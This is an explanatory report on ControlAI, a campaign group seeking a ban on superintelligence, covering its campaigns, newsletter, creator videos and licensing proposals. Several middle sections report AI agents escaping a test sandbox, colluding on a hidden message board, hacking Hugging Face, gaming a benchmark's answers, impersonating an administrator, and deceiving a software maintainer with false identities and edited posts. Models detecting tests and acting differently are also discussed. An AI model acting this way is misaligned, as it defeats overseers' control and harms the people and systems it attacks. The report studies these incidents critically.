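# ControlAI's newsletter, videos and campaign to ban superintelligence

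## ControlAI's origins, people and first campaigns

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, which it believes could cause human extinction. Andrea Miotti founded it in the United Kingdom in October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and still leads it. The group publishes a weekly newsletter, helps journalists and video creators cover the subject, and briefs lawmakers in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot.

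ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* argues for a ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. It says such a system could arrive before 2030. Nobody has a method for containing or controlling it. It could therefore kill everyone, no matter who built it or where, and ControlAI concludes that the ban has to apply everywhere. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) gave an earlier and fuller version of the argument. It attributed the danger to "scaling", the practice of building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems, and said that most AI research with concrete applications, such as cancer detection, has nothing to do with scaling.

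Much of the support for this argument is testimony. Miotti and Wasil cited the one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies, that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such testimony is good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but it does not establish how likely the danger is. The case for a ban also assumes that control techniques will not arrive before the systems that require them, and that governments can enforce a worldwide halt. Someone who rejects either assumption can accept the risk and still oppose the ban.

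### People, money and the link to Conjecture

ControlAI has close ties to Conjecture, an AI safety company that the researcher Connor Leahy co-founded in March 2022 and led as chief executive. Miotti had been Conjecture's head of strategy and governance, according to a draft Wikipedia article. *Taking control*, which appeared in the month ControlAI was founded, lists Miotti under both organisations and his co-author, Akash Wasil, under ControlAI only.

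Accounts of Leahy's role differ. According to Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* entry, which rests on a single source, Leahy co-founded ControlAI in November 2023. But ControlAI dates its formation to October, when Miotti and Wasil were already publishing under its name, and it gives the title of founder to Miotti. The evidence better supports Leahy working with the group from October 2023, when they pressed governments for a pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people in every area). Leahy then advised ControlAI while running Conjecture, and became its US director in 2026. Leahy announced the move that March, in a retrospective that also said Conjecture was closing down, and stepped down as Conjecture's chief executive the same year. Leahy also appears in videos about extinction risk.

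Tolga Bilge writes for the newsletter, sometimes with Miotti, as in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026). City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among ControlAI's backers but gives no sums. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers since November 2024.

ControlAI says it works like a startup. On its "About" page, as copied on Longterm Wiki, it promises measurable goals and "real-world results over long-term research". The group has published a list of achievements for each of its early campaigns. The claims in these lists are large, and other evidence supports some better than others.

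### Responsible scaling policies and the Bletchley summit

ControlAI's first campaign aimed to stop attendees of the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, from endorsing responsible scaling policies. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI* reports that representatives of 28 countries attended, along with industry leaders and researchers.

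A responsible scaling policy is a company's own rules for which safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models. The company tests each model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If it finds one, the policy requires stronger protections. By October 2023 Anthropic had published such a policy, and ARC Evaluations, an organisation that tests models, had proposed a general framework. The British government had put "responsible capabilities scaling" on the summit's agenda.

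Miotti and Wasil objected most strongly to where these policies place the burden of proof. In other high-risk industries, a company must show that its plans are safe before it proceeds. Under a scaling policy, development continues until a test shows that a model is already dangerous, which may be too late when the risk is extinction. They added that the tests were inadequate for this purpose, because nobody had a complete list of dangerous capabilities or reliable ways to measure them. Companies could also set their own limits and break them if they judged a competitor to be more reckless. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not yet know what safeguards its most advanced future systems would need.

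Better drafting could fix some of these faults, which were specific to the 2023 policies. The objection about the burden of proof is more fundamental because it applies to any scheme in which a company proceeds until a test fails. *On the UK Summit*, a review written at the time, made a reasonable reply in passing: once companies have published their policies, outsiders can compare them, press for better ones and ask governments to turn them into law.

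In place of voluntary policies Miotti and Wasil proposed three measures:

- A multinational consortium, MAGIC, would run the world's only AGI project in a secure facility and hold a "kill switch" to halt development elsewhere in an emergency.
- Governments would forbid anyone outside the consortium to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT.
- Companies working below that cap but above a lower danger threshold would have to give positive evidence of safety before they went ahead.

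ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims that in the weeks that followed, the campaign made AI a front-page topic in Britain, "reversed" the endorsement of scaling policies, and kept any such endorsement out of the summit's communiqué. It adds that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, avoided the term even when asked about it directly, and gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk.

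The claim is accurate about the communiqué, since the Bletchley Declaration does not endorse scaling policies. But the summit advanced them in practice, because its organisers pressed the major AI companies to publish safety policies of the kind often called responsible scaling policies. *On the UK Summit* records that all the biggest companies did so, even Meta, and counts this among the summit's real successes. ControlAI had set out to prevent official approval of such policies, but the government had just asked for more of them, whatever Sunak called them.

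The claim about the speech is also partly right. Sunak spoke at the Royal Society on 26 October, a date that Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) confirms. He quoted the extinction statement of May 2023 but then said that people need not lose sleep over the risk. The declaration was even weaker on this point, and *On the UK Summit* complained that it neglected existential risk.

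There is little evidence that ControlAI caused any of this. Fortune (2023) reported on a draft communiqué, dated 16 October, that already warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the most dangerous AI capabilities. The wording in the published declaration is "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The warning was therefore nearly final within about two weeks of the earliest date ControlAI could have started work, and officials were already negotiating the text with other governments.

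Before the summit, Miotti and Wasil had also set a standard for judging it. They would call the outcome "adequate" if everyone attending acknowledged that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit scaling. If the summit endorsed voluntary measures and left companies to govern themselves, the outcome would be "insufficient". By that standard, Bletchley came much closer to "insufficient", which is hard to reconcile with a list of victories.

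In the list, ControlAI also overstates an estimate, writing that the major labs admit AGI has a 10–25% chance of wiping out humanity. *Taking control* attributes the estimate to one person, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and describes it as the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which need not mean extinction.

### Foundation models and the EU AI Act

In November 2023 ControlAI turned its attention to the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators in Brussels were finishing. The dispute was over foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* defines them as general-purpose models with capabilities that their developers cannot predict.

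The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and built it around the uses of AI. According to Bareis (2023), negotiators later tried to add rules for the models themselves. The Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council favoured a tiered system with stricter duties for "high-impact" models. On 10 November, with the deadline less than four weeks away, Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter regulation, and talks stalled.

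ControlAI called the three governments' position an exemption and demanded that negotiators reject it. It argued that an exemption would leave the most powerful systems unregulated and burden small firms, since a startup that built a product on someone else's model would be liable for harms that originated in the model. "Exemption" was a simplification. According to a Euractiv report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation", meaning codes of conduct without sanctions at first. The difference may have mattered little to ControlAI, since it had opposed this kind of company self-regulation at Bletchley.

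Negotiators reached a deal in early December, and the Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024. The final text regulates foundation models under the name "general-purpose AI models". Providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act kept codes of practice as a way for providers to show compliance, but backed them with legal duties and fines. ControlAI is therefore right that the attempt to keep foundation models free of binding rules failed. The compromise still fell far short of what Miotti and Wasil had proposed in October, because the Act's strictest tier begins at ten times the computing power at which they would have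 banned training.

ControlAI goes further and says it "defeated" the exemption, but in its account it names no government, negotiator or amendment that the campaign influenced. The Parliament and the Spanish presidency had backed tiered rules before the campaign began, and others were lobbying on the same side. The Future of Life Institute, a larger and older organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, made its own case against the three governments in *Protect the EU AI Act*. ControlAI may have added to the pressure on the negotiators, but the available evidence does not show how much.

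### The deepfake campaign

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned against a more familiar harm, deepfakes. These are AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without the consent of the person they depict, that a reasonable person would take for real. They are used mainly for sexual imagery, fraud and misinformation. The choice of subject was partly strategic, as Leahy explained in an interview with TIME. Perrigo (2024), in *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, presents liability for developers of deepfake technology as Leahy's first step towards dealing with existential risk, alongside a call for a moratorium on large-scale AI experiments.

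Miotti and Wasil (2024) set out ControlAI's proposal in *Combatting deepfakes*. They describe a supply chain that starts with a few companies and ends with billions of potential users. A model developer trains an image or voice generator, a model provider offers it to the public, a compute provider rents out the hardware, and a user makes the deepfake. They argue that laws that punish only the user come too late, because a deepfake spreads widely before anyone removes it. They propose making it a crime to create and share deepfakes, letting victims sue, and holding everyone further up the chain liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable preventive steps.

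What counts as reasonable depends on a company or developer's place in the supply chain. Developers would have to train models to refuse such requests, show that users could not easily get round the refusals, and keep illegal material out of the training data. Model and compute providers would have to monitor their customers and cut off abusers, much as banks must check their clients to prevent money laundering. The requirements would be hardest on developers who release models for download. OpenAI can watch how people use its image generator and withdraw access, but the makers of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping tool that runs on a user's own computer, can do neither. Miotti and Wasil saw this as a reason for the law, but it is also the law's main drawback for anyone who values openly available software.

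Miotti and Wasil credited Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 with outlawing the sharing of intimate deepfakes and placing duties on social media companies, but the act did not cover model developers. A criminal justice bill then before Parliament would have covered the makers of deepfake tools, though perhaps only if prosecutors could prove that the makers intended the abuse.

The campaign worked through parliamentarians, a coalition and an open letter. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports the support of 64 UK legislators, a motion in the Scottish Parliament that named the group, and draft bills for both the UK and the US. The number of legislators is credible, since ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists just over sixty by name, from several parties and from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as Westminster. The list includes Harriet Harman, Danny Kruger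 and Baroness Kidron. ControlAI also offered any willing MP a ready-made amendment or a full private member's bill.

ControlAI's claim to have "spearheaded" the wider coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, is harder to accept because it conflicts with the Future of Life Institute's account. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says that the institute launched the campaign itself in February 2024, and lists ControlAI as one of the supporting organisations. The other members included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now, Plan International and the student group Encode Justice. *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024) announced later recruits from the music industry. ControlAI is right that most of these groups came from outside the field of AI risk, and its policy ideas may well have shaped the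 coalition's demands.

ControlAI probably deserves more credit for the open letter on deepfakes than the public record gives it. On 31 January 2024 the group published a short manifesto, ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), and three weeks later an open letter appeared under the same title. Both call deepfakes a growing threat to society and say that governments must impose obligations throughout the supply chain. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, put the letter together. The letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), does not mention ControlAI. The overlap in wording suggests that Critch drew on the manifesto or that both texts had a common source. The site that hosts the letter belongs to a company that Tallinn funds.

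The letter asked for somewhat less than ControlAI did. It called for criminalising all deepfake child pornography, punishing people who knowingly create or help spread harmful deepfakes, and holding software developers and distributors liable if their safeguards are too easy to circumvent. It did not mention compute providers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker both signed it. The letter had more than 850 signatories two days after publication, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024), and later reached 1,655.

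The law has since moved in the direction the campaigners wanted. In England and Wales it is now a crime to create, request or share a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publicly sharing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has also banned "nudification" apps, which is closer to ControlAI's idea of liability along the chain because it targets the tools themselves.

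ControlAI does not list any of these laws among its achievements. One possible link is Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, who signed its statement and later led the push in the House of Lords to make creating sexual deepfakes an offence. Her signature shows that she agreed with ControlAI, but not that the group influenced her or the ministers who accepted the change.

### The return to superintelligence

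ControlAI ended the deepfake campaign in June 2024. In October it published A Narrow Path, its plan for preventing superintelligence, and in March 2025 it began its lobbying programme, the Direct Institutional Plan. *ControlAI Past Campaigns*, Longterm Wiki's copy of ControlAI's campaigns page from March 2026, states that the current campaign "focuses on superintelligence" but does not explain why ControlAI stopped campaigning on other subjects.

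The change was smaller than it looks from the list of campaigns. The group's first policy paper was about extinction risk, and Leahy had presented deepfake rules as a step towards dealing with it. ControlAI appears to have dropped this indirect approach and returned to its original subject, keeping some of its methods and allies. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Lord Clement-Jones signed the deepfake statement, and ControlAI now lists both as supporters of its superintelligence campaign.

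## The weekly newsletter and the videos

ControlAI addresses the public through a newsletter and videos. Its staff write the newsletter, while other people make the most popular videos with ControlAI's money or advice. ControlAI also uses the newsletter and its own podcast to support its lobbying by asking their audience to contact lawmakers.

### A free weekly on Substack

The free newsletter appears on Substack, a platform for email newsletters. Its starting date is uncertain. Reletter's *ControlAI*, an entry in a newsletter directory, listed 167 issues by the autumn of 2026 and said the newsletter started three years earlier, at about the time ControlAI began. A weekly newsletter with that many issues would have started in the summer of 2023, before the organisation existed, so either ControlAI sometimes published more often or the count includes other posts. The newsletter was running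 by 2 October 2024, when ControlAI used it to present A Narrow Path.

Besides Bilge and Miotti, Reletter lists Leahy, Alex Amadori, Max Winga and a writer who goes by Gabe as authors. Amadori and Winga both did research at Conjecture before joining ControlAI.

The newsletter had more than 121,000 subscribers on 20 March 2026, according to the copy of its front page in Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*. It was then at controlai.news and later moved to blog.controlai.org, on the same domain as ControlAI's main site. Reletter shows newer subscriber numbers only to its paying customers. The March figure counts people signed up on Substack, not ControlAI's wider mailing list or the number who open each issue. Five editions from around October 2026 drew only 74 to 146 visible reactions each, apparently likes, but this is a poor guide to readership because people who read a newsletter in their inbox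 seldom click through to like it.

### From a news story to a claim about control

The edition of 20 August 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, moves from a news report to a much broader argument. Bilge and Miotti begin with OpenAI's announcement a week earlier that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Critical is the highest rating in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities. They also cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the Preparedness team, which judges whether a model has reached such a level. Under the framework, they add, OpenAI is supposed to halt development if it builds a model with critical cyber capabilities. Directly below, they ask worried readers to contact their lawmakers with ControlAI's tools.

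OpenAI's denial appears only after that request, so a reader who clicks at once will not have seen it. Bilge and Miotti report the denial clearly and contrast it with the newspaper's account, which cites several people familiar with the move and describes senior researchers going to other teams. Both accounts may describe the same reorganisation, since a company can break up a team and maintain that the work continues. Bilge and Miotti then recall the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years but disbanded it in less than a year. That history is a fair reason to distrust the company's assurances, though it does not show what happened to the Preparedness team.

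Bilge and Miotti then argue that, whether or not the team still exists, OpenAI is unprepared for superintelligence, and so is everyone else. They say OpenAI has admitted as much, and cite a company post from the same week. OpenAI repeated in the post that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. It also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks while it tightened security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

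"Admitted" is a strong word for this. The post shows that OpenAI found a danger it was not yet ready to handle, but also that it slowed down in response, which is what a safety framework is for. Bilge and Miotti answer that the company had no real choice. That may be true, but if so, the pause is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if stopping were optional.

Their main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating a computer. Bilge and Miotti say that the agents worked as a "swarm", had built a message board inside OpenAI that the company did not notice for months, and attacked without being told to. They conclude that OpenAI and companies like it "cannot control their AIs".

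Other accounts support most of the facts. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an edition of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, also reports that OpenAI's agents had cooperated before the attack, and that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. The evaluation group METR published its own investigation six days after ControlAI's edition and took no payment from OpenAI for it. Glyn Moody summarises METR's findings in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board in under a week.

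Bilge and Miotti wrote that the agents' motive was to get the answers to a test. METR found that the agents had worked out a general method for recovering the answer to any task in the test, so they had no need to steal an answer key. METR looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July, so it cannot confirm that the message board went unnoticed for months. It also did not examine the earlier incidents in training. Bilge and Miotti's claim that many of the agents were still in training at the time relies on a talk by two OpenAI employees at the Black Hat security conference.

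Whether this incident justifies saying "cannot control" depends on what control means. It shows that OpenAI had no guarantee that a model would stay within its limits, but one attack is much weaker evidence that models usually disobey instructions. The conditions also matter. Furze (2026) explains in *Rogue AI* that the agents were working on a benchmark of hacking tasks, and that OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet, and the isolation failed.

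Those conditions help ControlAI's case in one respect. The August edition extends Miotti and Wasil's 2023 complaint about late testing. Testing an agent requires giving it a computer to act on, so a capable enough agent can do damage during the test. Bilge and Miotti add two limits on what tests can reveal. Models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them. A test can also show that a capability or goal exists but not that it is absent, because nobody can yet read a model's aims from the billions of numbers that make it up. This is a good argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but it does not show that tests are useless. The Hugging Face attack came to light partly because researchers went back over what the agents had done.

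### The dispute over "rogue" AI

By the autumn, incidents like this one dominated the newsletter. In March it had led with a poll on superintelligence and an essay on losing control of agents. The five editions that Reletter lists from around October all concern hacking or the misbehaviour of agents:

- OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of attacks or other harmful activity by its AIs.
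- Wikipedia had suffered an attack by AI agents.
- Volunteers known as "swarm chasers" had traced a fleet of agents to a Chinese AI company and interviewed them about their tasks.
- AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on.
- India's cybersecurity agency had issued its most severe warning about AI agents attacking Indian organisations.

Four of the five titles contain the word "rogue", and none mentions extinction or superintelligence. ControlAI seems to have found that opening with a concrete attack works better than opening with an abstract danger.

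Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and hides more important questions. He does not mention ControlAI, but the criticism fits its headlines. Calling an agent "rogue" implies that it decided to defy the rules, when an agent that cheats on a task may only be doing what its training rewarded. The word can also shift attention from the company that built and released the system to the system itself. Furze makes a related point about a wider set of cases, including a personal assistant that bumped a stranger off a gym's waiting list. He argues that these cases should worry people because none of them involves a rogue AI.

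Moody's own examples make the word harder to give up. In one incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and made some edits under an administrator's name, with one letter replaced by a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. In another, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created several false identities to win over the volunteer who maintained it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. "Malfunction" is a poor description of behavior that adapts to opposition like this.

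The best reply to Moody is to keep the word "rogue" and apply it to any agent that acts outside the limits its operators set, whatever is going on inside it. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, takes roughly this approach and divides the behaviour into four types. Agents have already done two of these, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of their own containment. The other two, full escape and infiltration from the inside, remain hypothetical. Sourbut warns that people who blur these types will overreact to some events and underreact to others.

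This answers the complaint about anthropomorphism, but it sets a standard that ControlAI's headlines do not always meet. The October edition on India was titled "Rogue AI Agents Attack Indian Organizations", but according to its opening, some of the attacks came from cybercriminals who used AI deliberately. An agent that attacks on a criminal's orders is not rogue in any of Sourbut's senses. ControlAI does better on blame, because Bilge and Miotti direct their criticism at the companies.

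Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of escaping agents win AI companies publicity and impress investors. If so, ControlAI gives its opponents free advertising each week. But the companies have not behaved as though they wanted all of this publicity. According to Moody, OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki for months without disclosing it, and ControlAI complained in its edition on Wikipedia that outsiders bring many such cases to light.

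### The podcast, interviews and creators' videos

ControlAI began a podcast on 10 May 2025, hosted by Winga. Miotti and Leahy were the guests on the first episode, which was about extinction and how to prevent it. In the transcript, included in the copy of the episode's page in Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*, Leahy starts from first principles, describing intelligence as the ability to solve problems. In the accompanying text, ControlAI invites listeners to join an online discussion group and to write to their representatives, which it says takes less than a minute.

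The podcast has not become a regular programme, and ControlAI (2025) lists only two further episodes. In one, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, talked for more than an hour and a half about companies losing control of AI. In the other, Dr Waku, a research scientist with a YouTube channel, gave an introduction to AI security. All three episodes are long conversations with people who already take the danger seriously, so they probably appeal most to listeners who share their concern.

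Interviews on other people's programmes reach a more mixed audience. In the first episode, Winga introduced Leahy as an outspoken guest on news programmes, podcasts and debates about extinction risk. Winga also gives interviews and has appeared on BBC Arabic. ControlAI's website promotes such appearances and has its own short video introducing superintelligence.

Most of the large audiences come from creator collaborations, which are videos that independent creators make with ControlAI's help or money. In a summary of its results from December 2024 to January 2026, ControlAI (2026) counted 14 of these collaborations, with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. The subscriber total doesn't measure how many people watched the videos.

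The Washington Post reported view counts in April 2026, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration in 2025 had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million.

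The comparison explains why an organisation with fewer than 15 staff would choose to reach other people's audiences. It is less informative about persuasion, because SciShow had a large following before ControlAI sponsored it, and a view does not mean that someone watched to the end or changed their mind. The smaller number also leaves out anyone who heard the podcast elsewhere or saw ControlAI's staff on another channel. The Post did not say what either video cost, so its figures don't show whether the money was well spent.

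Miotti told the Post that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that creators are a big part of how people now get information. Creators also know how to win attention. One video from ControlAI's collaborations was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told other creators that one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then reached 10 million views. The murder detail came from the research paper he was covering, but the story shows that creators have an incentive to choose more alarming titles.

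### Who pays and who writes the script

Critics of the SciShow episode objected to its content and its sponsor. A video reply, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, disputed the episode's comparison of AI development with the Manhattan Project. It also described talk of extinction as industry propaganda that distracts from present harms such as disinformation. The blogger behind fromjason.xyz made a similar charge about the AI videos of Hank Green, SciShow's host, arguing that warnings of doom are a strategy to kill open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires.

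The charge of serving the industry fits ControlAI poorly, since it wants to ban superintelligence, which OpenAI says it is trying to build. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI attack people with ControlAI's views as "doomers". The complaint about open source has more substance, because a cap on training would restrict open developers, as ControlAI's deepfake proposals would have.

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, said in a video on 5 September 2026 that a lobbying organisation had offered her a high fee to argue that AI was about to destroy humanity. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article about the manufacture of anxiety over AI, recounts her story. The organisation would not name its funders, and it had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused the offer. Hossenfelder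 added that creators are also paid to promote the opposite message, and that they do not disclose most such deals.

The article does not name the organisation, and nothing in it points specifically to ControlAI. Her questions still apply to any group that pays creators, and ControlAI's record on them is mixed. It has been open about sponsoring SciShow, and Green acknowledged the arrangement to the Post. But its summary of results counts 14 collaborations without separating paid from unpaid ones.

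It is less clear how much editorial control ControlAI had. Its staff profile *Max Winga* credits him with advising on the scripts of more than a dozen partnered videos. That is close to the total ControlAI reported, so a member of its staff probably had some part in most of the scripts. Advising does not necessarily mean having a veto, and it may prevent mistakes on a technical subject. Green's case suggests that creators keep some independence. He told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted to show his viewers a range of opinions. A sponsor that demanded the frightened performance Hossenfelder described is unlikely to have been satisfied with him. Viewers could still judge ControlAI's influence better if each video stated what it had paid and whether it could ask for changes.

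ControlAI is one of several groups that pay creators for content about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned alongside it, has funded 30 projects by creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them, the Post reported. Opponents of regulation also pay creators. According to 虎嗅网, Build American AI pays them $5,000 for each optimistic post and has more than $140 million in political money behind it. Viewers can therefore learn little about which side is right from the payments alone, though the payments are a good reason to check the claims elsewhere.

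### What the audience did

ControlAI measures the effect of its publicity mainly by the number of messages people send to lawmakers. Its website has a page that helps people find and write to their representatives. The newsletter's links to that page are tagged by edition, so ControlAI can see which editions prompt readers to act. By its own count, more than 30,000 people in the US and UK used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages about extinction risk from superintelligence between December 2024 and January 2026.

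That is just over five messages per person. This may be partly because each voter in an American state has two senators and a representative, and partly because some people wrote more than once, so the number of people is the better measure of support. Thirty thousand is a lot of people for a small organisation to move to political action, but it is tiny compared with the videos' audience. It is about one person for every 670 subscribers of the creators ControlAI worked with, and some of those who wrote must have come through the newsletter or by other routes. Lawmakers can also learn less about a sender's conviction from a message that takes less than a minute than from a personal letter.

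ControlAI says on its website that UK lawmakers support its campaign partly because they have received thousands of these messages. This is plausible because politicians pay attention to their constituents. But ControlAI also reports that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs in person go on to support the campaign. Some of them may have heard from constituents first, so the message totals don't show how many would have supported it after the briefing alone.

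## A Narrow Path and the proposal to ban superintelligence

ControlAI published A Narrow Path, the fullest statement of its policy, in October 2024. Miotti and other ControlAI staff wrote it for governments. A Narrow Path assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction and proposes laws and institutions to stop anyone from building it. It does not propose ending AI research in general. Companies could still develop specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and an international laboratory would later build more powerful AI under human control.

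### The three phases

*A Narrow Path* divides the work into three phases: Safety (0), Stability (1) and Flourishing (2). In the Safety phase, countries pass laws and set up institutions to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Miotti explained that figure in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said that governments and scientists work slowly, and that the new institutions and the science of control would both take a long time. He also said that setting a fixed number made ControlAI check whether its measures would hold for that long or only help a little.

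The core of this phase is a set of prohibitions. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a letter to the White House, lists four:

- AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- AI must not improve or develop other AI systems.
- AI must not escape the environment its developers set for it, or reach outside systems in ways the regulator considers unsafe.
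- Nobody may develop or release an "unbounded" AI, meaning one without a robust argument that its dangerous capabilities are under control.

The rules on self-improvement and escape protect all the others, because an AI that can redesign itself or leave its environment can get around any other limit. OpenAI's agents broke the rule on escape when they hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. The rule on unbounded AI comes from ordinary engineering. Bridge builders calculate how much traffic a bridge can carry before anyone drives on it, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do months after release.

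ControlAI coined the term "found systems" so that the self-improvement rule would not cover ordinary software. The term refers to AI that, like ChatGPT, emerges from mathematical optimisation instead of from code that a person wrote. Miotti's example of a clear breach was GPT-4 giving considerable help in developing GPT-5, whereas an AI that transcribed the developers' meetings would be legal. He acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) accused the leading companies of cutting humans out of AI development altogether. The rule might have required modest changes in 2024, but it would now forbid much of how these companies work.

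The Stability phase is meant to stop competition between countries from undoing the first phase. An international commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor large stocks of AI chips and check that each country enforced the rules. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do research too dangerous for private companies. It would work under military-grade security and, once it had shown its results to be safe, share them with member countries. GUARD resembles MAGIC, the consortium Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023.

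In the Flourishing phase, researchers would develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and use that science to build "transformative" AI that remains a tool. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that this still would not mean building superintelligence. If researchers could identify the level at which AI becomes able to overpower people, they could stop a safe distance below it.

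### A developer under the licensing rules

ControlAI later turned the Safety phase into *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for lawmakers in any country. The brief proposes an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence, with thresholds that depend on computing power.

Suppose a company wants to train a general chatbot with 3 × 10^25 operations. Training above 10^25 operations requires a licence, so the company must apply before it starts and submit a plan for managing the risks and for shutting the system down if they become unacceptable. It also needs a data centre. Any centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which takes roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs a compute licence. The operator must keep track of its hardware and verify its customers' identities. A centre just below that limit would have to run non-stop for more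 than three years to perform 10^25 operations.

The company must then argue that the chatbot will not use any dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Miotti suggested that a developer might show that its training data contained no chemistry at all, or use a technique that determines what a model can do by examining its internal workings. Neither is practical for a general chatbot today, because leaving out chemistry would make it much less useful and no available technique can reliably rule out a dangerous ability. A strict reading of the rule could therefore take existing chatbots off the market.

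If a startup builds a legal assistant on the finished model, it needs an application licence. Approval is automatic unless the startup has made the model significantly more capable. If the original company had used only 5 × 10^24 operations, it would not have needed a training licence, but the four prohibitions would still apply. If the company broke them, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and prosecute it.

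ControlAI had softened its policy since 2023, when Miotti and Wasil wanted to ban private training above a tenth of the licensing threshold. The licensing threshold is the same as the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but the Act does not require a licence.

### Defining the banned system

ControlAI's definitions of superintelligence differ. Its website describes superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The first prohibition sets a much lower bar, human intelligence in general tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a separate treaty proposal, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that beat most people at most office work, but could not overpower a government or outdo the best scientists, might be illegal under ControlAI's licensing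 rules without being superintelligent under the website's or the treaty proposal's definition.

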